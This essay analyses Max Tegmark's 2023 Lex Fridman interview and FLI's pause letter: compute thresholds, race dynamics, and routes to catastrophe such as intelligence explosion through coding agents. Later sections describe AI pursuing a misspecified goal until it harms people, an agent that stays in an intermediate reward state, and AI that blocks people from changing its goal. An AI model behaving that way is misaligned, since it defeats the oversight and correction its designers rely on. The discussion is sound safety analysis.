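# Max Tegmark's case for halting AI development: Lex Fridman Podcast #371

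## The episode and the letter behind it

Max Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit he co-founded in 2014. In April 2023 he made his third appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose host also does AI research at MIT. Fridman (2023) released the conversation, which lasts two hours and 53 minutes, on 13 April as episode 371, *Max Tegmark: The Case for Halting AI Development*. FLI had just published the open letter that prompted it (the "pause letter"), which asked AI companies to temporarily stop training their largest models.

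The letter came out shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and, as a result, can write code, pass exams and hold a conversation. Tegmark told Fridman that its reasoning was remarkable for so simple a design, and that the technology had arrived faster than he expected when he helped start FLI.

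Tegmark and Fridman use two terms throughout the conversation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost any mental task, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every such task. In April 2023, few people thought GPT-4 was AGI, and nobody thought it was superintelligent. Tegmark was concerned about how far AI was from reaching these levels and how little anyone had prepared for them.

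FLI exists to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Its other well-known founder is Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, described FLI as funded and advised by Elon Musk, and Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* put Musk's 2015 donation at $10 million. Musk signed the letter, and he had co-founded OpenAI and fallen out with it, so some suspicion about motives was natural. But according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI's staff, not Musk, wrote the letter, consulting AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

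The chapter list on the Lex Fridman Podcast page shows that the letter takes up about 25 minutes of the episode. Two chapters lead up to it. One is about alien civilisations. In it, Tegmark guesses that no other civilisation in the observable universe has got as far technologically as humans have, and that the first alien mind we meet will be one we build. The other chapter is named after his book *Life 3.0*. According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a machine-made summary of the conversation, bacteria are Life 1.0 because they cannot learn within a lifetime, animals with brains are Life 2.0 because they can, and Life 3.0 could replace its own hardware as well as its software.

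After discussing the letter, Fridman and Tegmark talk for nearly half an hour about keeping control of AI and cover regulation and job automation in shorter chapters. A 22-minute chapter named after Musk moves on from him to how people might come to trust a machine smarter than they are. The two then discuss open-source software and how AI may kill all humans. The last half-hour covers consciousness (Tegmark does not know whether GPT-4 is conscious), nuclear winter and the famine that would follow a nuclear war, and questions one might ask an AGI.

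### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the stage in which a lab feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Chatting with the finished GPT-4 is not training, so the request did not cover existing products.

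FLI said the pause had to be public and verifiable, and had to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange that quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". FLI did not explain how the pause would be verified. Kahn (2023) pointed this out on the first morning of press coverage, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023) made the same point, and added that a government moratorium seemed unlikely within six months.

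The labs and independent experts were also to write a shared set of safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote to that phrase, FLI claims ample legal precedent, but the example it gives is the OECD's AI principles, under which systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker standard, which a car can meet without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

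Meanwhile researchers were to turn to making current systems more accurate, robust and interpretable, and developers were to help policymakers build the machinery of AI governance. FLI listed seven things it wanted at a minimum:

- regulators dedicated to AI;
- oversight of the most capable systems, and tracking of large stocks of computing power;
- watermarks and other marks of origin, so that people can tell real material from synthetic and trace leaked models;
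- a system of auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions with the resources to handle the economic and political disruption, especially the disruption to democracy.

FLI conceded in its FAQ that all this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and presented the pause as a way to channel political will toward it.

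The letter cited OpenAI to justify its timing. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit how fast their computing power grew. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." In these statements, at least, the two organisations disagreed more about when to slow down than about whether to do so at all.

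### How far this was from "halting AI development"

The title of Fridman's episode is much broader than the letter's request. FLI wrote in the letter, "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". In the FAQ, it repeated that research could continue, that existing products could stay on the market, and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". A university group studying small models, a start-up building a product on GPT-4, and the OpenAI staff refining GPT-4 would all have continued their work.

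The pause the letter calls for could last longer than six months. In *FLI open letter*, a LessWrong discussion thread from the time, one commenter declined to sign because he did not believe any protocol could show future AI to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and he did not want to be on record as saying that the labs could find one in six months. Another replied that the wording was "at least" six months, so someone with that doubt could sign and read the letter as support for an indefinite pause. Both readings fit the text. FLI never wrote down what would happen if the protocols were not ready after six months. The letter is most fairly described as calling for a halt at the very top of the field, with a minimum length and no stated maximum.

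The letter was also narrower than Tegmark's worries. He told Fridman that developers should not teach a powerful AI to write code, connect it to the internet, let it learn how to manipulate people, or offer it through an interface that lets other programs call on it automatically. Developers could already do all of these with existing models. In late March, OpenAI released a plug-in that let GPT-4 browse the web, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* noted, and a pause on training bigger models would not have affected it.

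### Where to draw the line

FLI did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticized the omission. On 13 April, the day the Tegmark episode came out, Fridman asked him about the letter at an MIT event, which Altman joined by video link. "The letter is missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause," Altman said, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He also objected that an early draft had named "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" as one of the systems to stop, and said OpenAI was not training a GPT-5. He added that the company was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter left out.

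An earlier version of the letter did contain the GPT-5 error, but FLI had removed the phrase from the final version. The last complaint is fair and close to Tegmark's own point about code and the internet, though it is odd coming from the man whose company was doing those things.

On the missing definition, FLI had already replied in its FAQ. Most researchers, it wrote, regard the total amount of computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This quantity is training compute, the number of calculations a lab performs to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is

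training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of words it reads. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The appeal for a regulator is that a lab has to plan this figure before training starts. Nobody can measure what a model is able to do until it exists.

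This only partly answered Altman. FLI offered no number, and it could not use the obvious one, GPT-4's training compute, because OpenAI had left that out of its technical report, along with the model's size and design. One commenter in the LessWrong thread called the request "kind of nonsensical" because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a given system would exceed GPT-4. That goes too far, since a threshold does not have to sit exactly at GPT-4 to be useful, and lawmakers later picked round figures. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two of them: the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the United States used 10²⁶ in its AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration later dropped.

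So a compute threshold was workable in law, but it may not keep tracking what people care about. Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, so it would no longer cover only a very small pool of actors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, but warns that regulators who use a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

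A worse problem is that labs learn to get more out of the same compute, and a cap gives them a reason to try harder. Another commenter in the 2023 LessWrong thread refused to sign for this reason, expecting a limit on scale to push researchers toward efficiency. Efficiency improved a great deal without any cap. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 by Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Someone replied there that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed models at or near the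 frontier.

By late 2026 the labs themselves were looking for a better way to measure models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One was that loss takes no account of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to do things like solve science problems and write code.

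Altman's criticism has therefore held up well against any lasting limit, but it was weaker against FLI's request in March 2023. Commenters who disliked the letter could not name anyone besides OpenAI who was training something bigger than GPT-4. OpenAI could have supplied the missing number itself for a voluntary pause of a few months among a handful of companies.

### Dates and signatures

FLI's page dates the letter 22 March 2023, but press coverage began a week later. Kahn's story in Fortune went up at 6:34 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 29 March. Vice reported that the letter was published on Tuesday and the Mail & Guardian said Wednesday, possibly because of time zones. The week's gap is probably due to an embargo. FLI has confirmed that it circulated the letter under embargo and that somebody shared it on social media too early. FLI most likely had the text ready for invited signatories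 around 22 March and made it public on the night of 28 March.

According to one listener, Tegmark recorded the conversation a few hours before FLI published the letter, but Fridman's spoken introduction quotes the FAQ, which FLI dated 31 March. These can both be true if Fridman recorded the introduction afterwards, as podcast hosts often do. The conversation also mentions an essay by Yuval Noah Harari and Tristan Harris that The New York Times ran on 24 March, so "before publication" must mean before the letter's public release, not before the date on FLI's page. If so, Tegmark was speaking on about 28 March, before critics had responded to the letter, and his arguments in the episode are not replies to Altman or anyone else who attacked it.

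The signature counts need similar care. News reports on 29 March gave a little over 1,000 names. Two days later, Akhil (2023) claimed over 30,000 in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. Fridman gives more than 50,000 in his introduction, but FLI's page later showed 31,810 and then 33,705.

Some of the early signatures were fake. People had signed as Altman, as Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and as Xi Jinping of the "Poeple's Republic of China". FLI said that the early leak had let people add names maliciously before it was ready to publish widely, and that it had since improved its process and verified everyone at the top of the list. But the leak explains only the first wave. Brandon Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that FLI's vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, told him the institute had removed fake signatures from Altman and Bill Gates and tightened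 its vetting. After the embargo lifted, Altman's name appeared again, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top. The underlying problem was that the form published names before anyone checked them, which FLI could have avoided with or without a leak.

FLI then stopped displaying new names so that the vetting could catch up, but kept collecting them. The totals probably differ because 50,000 includes everyone who filled in the form, while the figures in the low thirty thousands include only the people whose names FLI was willing to show. The lower figures are safer to cite.

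## Why competing labs could not stop by themselves

Only a handful of companies could train a model bigger than GPT-4 in 2023, and several of their leaders had said publicly that AI could be dangerous. The companies might have been able to arrange a pause with a few phone calls. Much of Tegmark's case depends on his explanation of why they didn't.

Tegmark did not blame the lab leaders. He told Fridman that they were idealistic people who saw enormous potential in AI and had ended up in a race they could not leave. If one lab slowed down, its rivals would take its customers, and its shareholders could replace the chief executive with someone who would speed up again. Chief executives can foresee this, so even those who would like to stop carry on. Tegmark thought the way out was public pressure on the whole sector at once. If every lab paused together, none would lose ground to the others,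 and the chief executives could tell their shareholders so.

The Future of Life Institute made the same argument a little more cautiously in its FAQ, writing that the labs would probably like a pause themselves but "might feel competitive pressure" to continue. Tegmark later said that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause. That is hard to check, and a chief executive could easily say so to a campaigner without meaning it.

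The step about shareholders is weaker than it sounds. Tegmark's list of major developers included Google and Meta, where the founders hold most of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot force out anyone the founders want to keep. OpenAI answered to a non-profit board that its investors did not elect. But when that board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff and investors objected so strongly that he returned within a week. The board's complaint was about his candour, not a pause, but the episode still suggests that commercial pressure can work without a shareholder vote, because staff can leave for a rival and investors can invest elsewhere. Tegmark's conclusion holds if "shareholders" means everyone whose money or labour a lab needs.

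### Moloch

Tegmark calls this kind of trap Moloch, after an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children. The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and gave it its modern meaning in *Meditations on Moloch*. He describes a "multipolar trap", in which many parties compete for one thing and each can get a little more of it by giving up something else they value. Once one party does this, the others have to follow or fall behind. In the end, everyone has the same rank as before but has lost what they gave up. Alexander's examples include arms races, fish farming and governments that cut taxes to attract business from each other.

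Tegmark gave Fridman some examples of his own. One was overfishing, where a crew that holds back mostly leaves more fish for the other boats. Another was the beauty filters influencers apply to their pictures. Once some influencers use them, the rest look worse by comparison and use them too. He may have got this one from the former poker player Liv Boeree, who discussed it in *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023), an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast from less than two weeks before the pause letter. His third example, social media, is the closest to AI. He said no platform could adopt a less manipulative algorithm without losing revenue to competitors that kept theirs.

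He also drew a parallel with capitalism. Free markets were introduced for efficiency, he said, and for a long time they improved life. But the economy kept optimising for profit alone after that stopped helping (he mentioned the rainforest), and companies grew large enough to capture their regulators. Those companies now see that they can profit from ever more capable AI, even if building it is reckless. He cited a theorem on over-optimisation to argue that an AI pursuing a single goal could go wrong in the same way. He saw "the same villain in both cases" and said that anyone who worries about late-stage capitalism should therefore worry about superintelligence. Daily Kos' *If you worry about Late Capitalism worry about AI* has a rough transcript of the passage.

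The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse*, complained that in the interview Tegmark "simply refuses to talk about capitalism" and brings in a folk demon, Moloch, where he should use political economy. According to Carrigan, Tegmark sometimes uses Moloch as a synonym for competition between firms and sometimes as if it were a real force acting on people. The claim about capitalism is wrong, since Tegmark said outright that he meant the capitalist Moloch. The criticism of how he uses Moloch has some merit. Carrigan quotes him saying that Moloch is tricking us and "we still have no choice but to fall for it", which, if literally true, would have made writing a letter pointless.

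A broader word than capitalism is useful, though, because two governments can race to build weapons against each other without having shareholders. In a passage that Daily Kos quotes, Alexander says that capitalism is a big piece of Moloch but "doesn't quite fit". Nationalising the labs would solve the problem if profit were its only cause, but it would not stop countries from competing.

Tegmark told Fridman how people had escaped such traps before, so he did not really believe that they have no choice. Evolution gave them compassion, which inhibits most people from killing each other. Gossip punishes cheats in groups small enough for everyone to know each other. Legal systems do the same among strangers, and arms control treaties do it among states. For AI, he wanted rules that applied to every company, so that they could keep competing without anyone gaining by being careless. AI was moving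 too fast for regulators to write such rules in time, so he wanted a pause to let them catch up.

Alexander was much less hopeful about ordinary institutions. He put his hope in a "Gardener", a single power that would protect human values and stop the competition, and he had a superintelligent AI in mind for the role. Tegmark adopted Alexander's account of the problem but did not take up this solution.

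### When racing pays

A simple example, which does not come from the episode, shows when the argument holds. Two labs each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. But if one or both labs race, there is a probability p of disaster, in which case both get −10 instead.

A lab that races while the other pauses therefore expects 4 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, or 4 − 14p. The remaining entries work the same way:

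| | Other lab pauses | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab pauses** | 3 | 1 − 11p |
| **This lab races** | 4 − 14p | 2 − 12p |

If there is no risk of disaster (p = 0), each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the purest form of Moloch.

A higher risk changes one column of the table. If the other lab pauses, pausing becomes the better choice once 4 − 14p falls below 3, which happens when p is above 1/14, or about 7%. If the other lab races, racing is still the better choice at any risk below 100%, because the danger is there anyway and a lab would be no safer if it paused. Above 7%, then, each lab does best by doing whatever the other one does.

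At a 10% risk, a lab should pause only if it is at least 69% sure that the other lab will pause too. (For a risk p, the threshold is (1 − p) ÷ 13p.) A vague promise from a competitor may not make it that sure, but an inspection might. FLI was right to ask for a verifiable pause, but it didn't say how anyone would verify it, which was a serious gap.

The labs also have to roughly agree about the risk. Suppose one puts it at 2% and the other at 20%. The first will race whatever the other does. The second knows this and expects a loss either way, but it races too because it expects −0.4 from racing and −1.2 from pausing. So anyone who wants a joint pause has to convince the labs of the danger as well as get them to trust each other.

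The example favors Tegmark's argument by assuming that a second racer adds no danger, though two labs in a hurry may well cut more corners than one. If joining the race raised the risk from 10% to more than 17.5%, a lab would do better to stay out even while its rival raced, and the claim that no lab can pause alone would be false.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply to Alexander, argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish. If they were only 95% selfish, it argues, they would have another way out. In the two-lab example, this makes little difference. If each lab gives the other's payoff a weight of 5%, the threshold drops from about 7% to about 6%. But a real disaster would hit billions of people outside both labs, and a lab that cared even slightly about each of them would find racing much less attractive.

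### "But China!"

Rules for American companies do not restrict companies elsewhere. The loudest objection Tegmark heard was that China would get ahead if American labs paused. Tegmark (2023) shortened this to "But China!" and gave two replies in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a TIME essay published twelve days after the podcast.

Tegmark's first reply was that six months would not decide a geopolitical race. The Future of Life Institute had written in its FAQ that six months was too short for others to catch up, which is probably part of why that length was chosen. The pause would give the labs time to agree on something and outside experts time to draft rules, while the leaders stayed ahead. Tegmark thought the experts could draft the rules quickly.

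This reply works if the leaders are more than six months ahead. FLI did not estimate the gap, and even a country that keeps its lead loses six months of it. The bigger problem is that the reply cannot justify a longer pause, and FLI had set no maximum. Each added month weakens the claim that rivals have no time to catch up. By October 2024 Tegmark was arguing in *The Hopium Wars* that beneficial AGI would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for, and even a rival far behind could catch up in that time.

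So a long pause depends entirely on his second reply, that this is a "suicide race". He defined this in *The Hopium Wars* as a race in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line, unlike an arms race, whose winner is better off than the loser. He was attacking the "entente" strategy of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a coalition of democracies scales up AI quickly, denies its adversaries chips, and uses its lead to set the terms. Tegmark expected China to respond by racing too, with both sides skimping on safety.

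The definition is clear, but it doesn't settle which kind of race this is. As Tegmark says, that depends on whether people learn to control AGI before they build it, and he thinks they probably won't. He adds that Amodei and others who favour the entente agree that machines smarter than people could take over, but predict that they will keep control of their own. Someone who believes that sees an ordinary arms race, which one side can win.

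One commenter under the essay thought the main disagreement was whether losing control to machines is worse, or more likely, than permanent authoritarian rule, and guessed that Amodei considers authoritarian rule much more likely. The risk of such rule makes pausing harder to justify in the two-lab example. If the labs are countries, the one that pauses alone might get −5 instead of 1, because its people must live under the other's dominance. At a 10% risk of disaster, each country would then have to be 94% sure that the other will pause, up from 69%. Tegmark is right that it does not matter whether you are American or Chinese once you are extinct, but his point leaves out every future in which people survive and one government dominates.

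His best answer is that China has its own reasons to hold back. Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that Beijing had cracked down on its technology companies harder than Washington had, and that the Communist Party was terrified of a Chinese company building a superintelligence and overthrowing it. Each government could first restrain its own companies out of self-interest, and the two could then talk to each other as the Americans and Soviets did about nuclear war. This would ease the problem of trust, since each side would have a motive to stop that did not depend on the other. However, a party that fears being overthrown by a company might build the system itself, so Tegmark's argument depends on Beijing believing that neither it nor anyone else could control a superintelligence.

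He was still making the argument in November 2024, shortly after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. He told Euronews (2024) that countries were in a suicide race, but that national safety standards could stop the race among American companies. The distinction is sensible, because Congress can bind every American lab at once and no body has that power worldwide.

People can also use the Moloch argument against Tegmark's case for a halt. In a later LessWrong post, quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he described a camp that considers superintelligence inevitable and therefore wants its own company or country to build it first. He says its members cite capitalism, China and "Molloch", among other reasons. They accept his account of the trap and conclude that they need to win. His account cannot settle who is right, because in the two-lab example either racing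 or stopping can make sense, depending on the risk and on what the other lab will do.

### Gates's objection and two precedents

Bill Gates doubted that a pause could work. "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges," he told Reuters in early April 2023 (Pringle, 2023, *'It won't solve the challenges'*). He did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should.

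FLI asked all labs to pause, not just one group, and Tegmark's central argument was that asking only one would fail. Gates also asked who could stop, and the answer was the few companies able to train something beyond GPT-4. His question about whether other countries would stop was stronger, and it is the same as the China objection. His question about why labs should stop reflects a real disagreement. He saw "huge benefits" in AI and wanted to identify the "tricky areas", which suggests that he thought the risk of disaster was low. If the risk is low enough, the two-lab example supports his position. He had also co-founded Microsoft, which had just invested another $10 billion in OpenAI.

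Tegmark argues that such restraint is possible because biologists have managed it. His main example is a halt in the 1970s to experiments with recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Leading biologists called for the halt in July 1974, and a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on rules in February 1975 under which most of the work could resume. The halt lasted about seven months, close to the length of the pause that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) requested. FLI says the conference prohibited some experiments, made the rest safer and led to huge progress in biotechnology.

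The incentives at Asilomar were less like those in AI. Most of the scientists worked at universities on public grants, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. Biologists competed, and one who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but no investor was going to move billions to another laboratory. Asilomar shows that worried scientists can stop together, but it is weak evidence about whether they could do so under the commercial pressure that Tegmark blames for the AI race.

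His other precedent is human cloning, which scientists have largely left alone although it might make money. He seems to have told Fridman that China jailed a scientist for cloning humans. The case that fits is that of He Jiankui, whom a Chinese court sentenced to three years in prison in 2019, but his offence involved editing the genes of human embryos, not cloning. The difference matters little to the argument, because China still punished one of its own scientists for going too far. But cloning is a weaker precedent for AI because it offers a country much less than AI offers whoever gets ahead. A smaller gain makes a pause easier to keep. If the lone racer in the two-lab example got 2.5 instead of 4, pausing together would be stable even with no risk of disaster.

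### "Don't Look Up" and the 10% figure

Only a public that is paying attention can put pressure on every lab at once, and Tegmark told Fridman that there was hardly any serious public debate about building machines smarter than people. That spring he compared the situation to Adam McKay's 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, in which two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy the Earth and have a workable plan to deflect it. Celebrity gossip crowds them out of the news, politicians stall, and a businessman persuades the president to let the comet come closer so that he can mine it. McKay meant the film as a satire on climate change, but Tegmark thought it fitted AI even better. He named it when TIME asked him later in 2023 which film best represented the likely future of AI.

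Tegmark builds his TIME essay around thirteen excuses for ignoring the "asteroid", his metaphor for advanced AI. Some people say there isn't one, because only brains can be intelligent. Others say it is decades away, or that talking about it distracts from bias and job losses. He restates "But China!" as "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". The businessman's excuse, that the asteroid is too valuable to deflect, probably fits the labs best, because the companies building AI expect to profit enormously from it.

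The comparison is weaker on the science. The film's audience knows that the astronomers are right, and astronomers can calculate a comet's path from observations and check each other's work. Nobody can calculate how AI will develop in this way, so Tegmark relies on a survey. He writes that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. The two questions about extinction received only 149 and 162 answers. "Half of AI researchers" therefore means half of a group of about 150 people, who make up less than 4% of those contacted.

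AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a median of 10% for the chance that people fail to control advanced AI and that this causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Tegmark also left out the second half of that phrase. When the survey asked about AI causing the same outcomes in any way, the median was 5%. If the respondents were consistent, this figure would be at least as high as the first, because failing to control AI is one of the ways. The discrepancy looks like noise from small groups guessing at a probability they have rarely tried to estimate.

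The survey still has some value despite these problems. People who worry about AI might be keener to answer, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers obscured the topic in their invitations, paid people to take part and sent many reminders. A much larger repeat in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, had similar results. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Tegmark could more safely have said "between a third and a half of the researchers who answered", which is still alarming.

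The threshold in the two-lab example is about 7%, so the small difference between medians of 5% and 10% changes what the labs would do. Two labs that believed the 5% median would race even if each could fully monitor the other. If they believed the 10% median, they could keep to a pause they were able to verify.

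## The routes to disaster and to a good outcome

Tegmark told Fridman that AI could cause disaster in several ways, none of which requires it to hate people. Humans have driven many species extinct by destroying their habitats, usually because they wanted the land for something else, and he thought AI could do the same to humans.

### AI that speeds up its own development

Tegmark said people should not teach a powerful AI to code, connect it to the internet, teach it to manipulate people, or let others build agents on it. The list is about what a model can do outside a chat window. He called GPT-4 an oracle because it only answered questions. But a programmer with access to its interface can write a loop that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The model is then part of an agent, a system that acts on the world to reach a goal.

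On manipulation, he cited Stuart Russell's view that nobody should teach an AI about human psychology. Developers had already broken that rule by training models on much of the internet, which includes plenty of psychology. Tegmark thought social media companies had broken it too, with algorithms that learn from users how to steer their behaviour.

Tegmark worried about models that can program because they can help build their successors. He told Fridman that large language models could act as a bootloader, the small program that starts a larger one, for a more powerful AI. He called this their biggest risk, ahead of misinformation and cyberattacks.

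He compared the resulting intelligence explosion to population growth, in which two people become four and then eight. If intelligence can create more intelligence than it started with, and the result can do the same, growth is exponential until the laws of physics limit it. The process could start gently. Coding assistants seemed about a year away from making programmers five to ten times faster, and Tegmark inferred that if coding took a fifth of the time, the next generation of AI would arrive in a fifth of the time.

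That would be true if coding were the only work involved. Suppose it takes half the time, and the other half goes to deciding what to try, waiting for training runs and making sense of the results. If coding becomes five times faster, it takes a tenth of the original total time, and the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.7 times, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

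An explosion needs each generation to shorten the next. A single speed-up, such as from 12 months per generation to 7.2, makes progress faster but still steady. If every generation took 60% as long as the one before, starting at 12 months, infinitely many would fit into 12/(1 − 0.6) = 30 months, so the pattern would have to break before then. Whether generations can keep getting shorter depends mostly on the half of the work that isn't coding.

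OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents finished without help 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results were uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that the agents failed at 75% of tasks involving inference code, which runs finished models. If 46% of all research work vanished, research would go about 1.9 times as fast, but the real share is probably lower because staff choose which tasks to hand over.

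Tegmark overestimated what faster coding would do by itself, but the process he described is under way, and OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that faster progress was creating new dangers and asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

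### A slightly wrong goal

An AI could also cause a disaster by doing exactly what its designers wrote down. Tegmark explained this with a journey. Suppose you set out for a town 100 miles away and steer 5 degrees off course. You get closer for a long time, and just before the 100-mile mark you pass within about 9 miles of the town (100 × sin 5°). If you carry on in the same straight line, then after 200 miles you are

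√(200² + 100² − 2 × 200 × 100 × cos 5°) ≈ 101 miles

from the town, farther away than when you started. The error never grew. You just kept going, and for the first half of the trip all the evidence said you were doing well.

The over-optimisation theorem that Tegmark cited to Fridman is probably from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The result matches his description, and Hadfield-Menell had become his colleague at MIT by the time of the interview.

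In their model, people care about L features of the world but give a machine a goal that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so pushing one feature up eventually means pushing another down. The machine then raises its score as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, however low a level of human welfare you name, the machine eventually takes people below it if two conditions hold:

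- Going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.
- At least one feature missing from the goal can fall far enough to do that much harm.

It makes no difference which features the designers pick or how the machine optimises.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. A balanced site with 5 of each scores 20. If the designers tell the machine to maximise only revenue and engagement, the site ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. The loss is much worse where a neglected feature can fall far below zero.

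The theorem assumes that the goal never changes and nobody intervenes, which is not how companies run a website. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular corrections can avoid the loss. People look at the current state, give the machine a new goal naming the features that now matter most, and repeat. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop people from changing its goal.

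So the theorem supports Tegmark's fear of AI that is too fast or too powerful to correct more than it supports a general fear of optimisation. It also gives a reason to limit how strongly a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats such limits as an established line of work and lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper under it.

Designers can get a goal wrong by rewarding a means to it, as well as by leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent gets a small reward for reaching an intermediate state and a far larger one for reaching the real goal. But after reaching the goal, the agent takes a very long time to return to where it can receive any reward. It gets more reward on average by staying in the intermediate state forever, so it never does what its designers wanted.

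Tegmark preferred Russell's remedy, which is to build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore keep asking. The machines would infer human goals from people's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. One difficulty is that a machine becomes less uncertain as it learns, so it has less reason to ask, even when its conclusions are wrong.

Timing is another difficulty. Tegmark compared it to raising children, who go through a stage lasting some years when they are old enough to understand their parents' goals and young enough to adopt them. An AI that improves quickly might pass through that stage in very little time, and it might outgrow its goals afterwards.

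### People whom nobody needs

Tegmark thought most people could lose out even if AI does exactly what its owners want, because groups that are no longer needed tend to fare badly. His example was the horse, which people kept in huge numbers until they had cars. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. The labour movement could win better pay and conditions because employers needed workers, but a strike by people whose work a machine can do costs an employer nothing.

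Unlike horses, people can vote and own shares, and those who lose their jobs can still tax the companies that replaced them. But this depends on governments continuing to answer to voters, and governments have also needed people as soldiers and taxpayers. Tegmark warned Fridman that military AI could let very few people dominate everyone else. If that happened, voting might give people little power, so his argument is stronger when he combines unemployment with concentrated military power than when he relies on unemployment alone.

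Tegmark expected AI to take interesting jobs, including coding and journalism. OpenAI is a good place to look for early signs, and people there have kept their jobs while using a lot of AI. The median researcher used $2,400 of it a day at list prices in October 2026, according to OpenAI, and Udinmwen put the heaviest use at up to $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. A company that gives each researcher that much AI and still employs the researcher presumably thinks the two are worth more together. But researchers at a leading lab are in an unusually strong position, and an ordinary programmer could lose work or pay long before they do.

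### Running only code that comes with a proof

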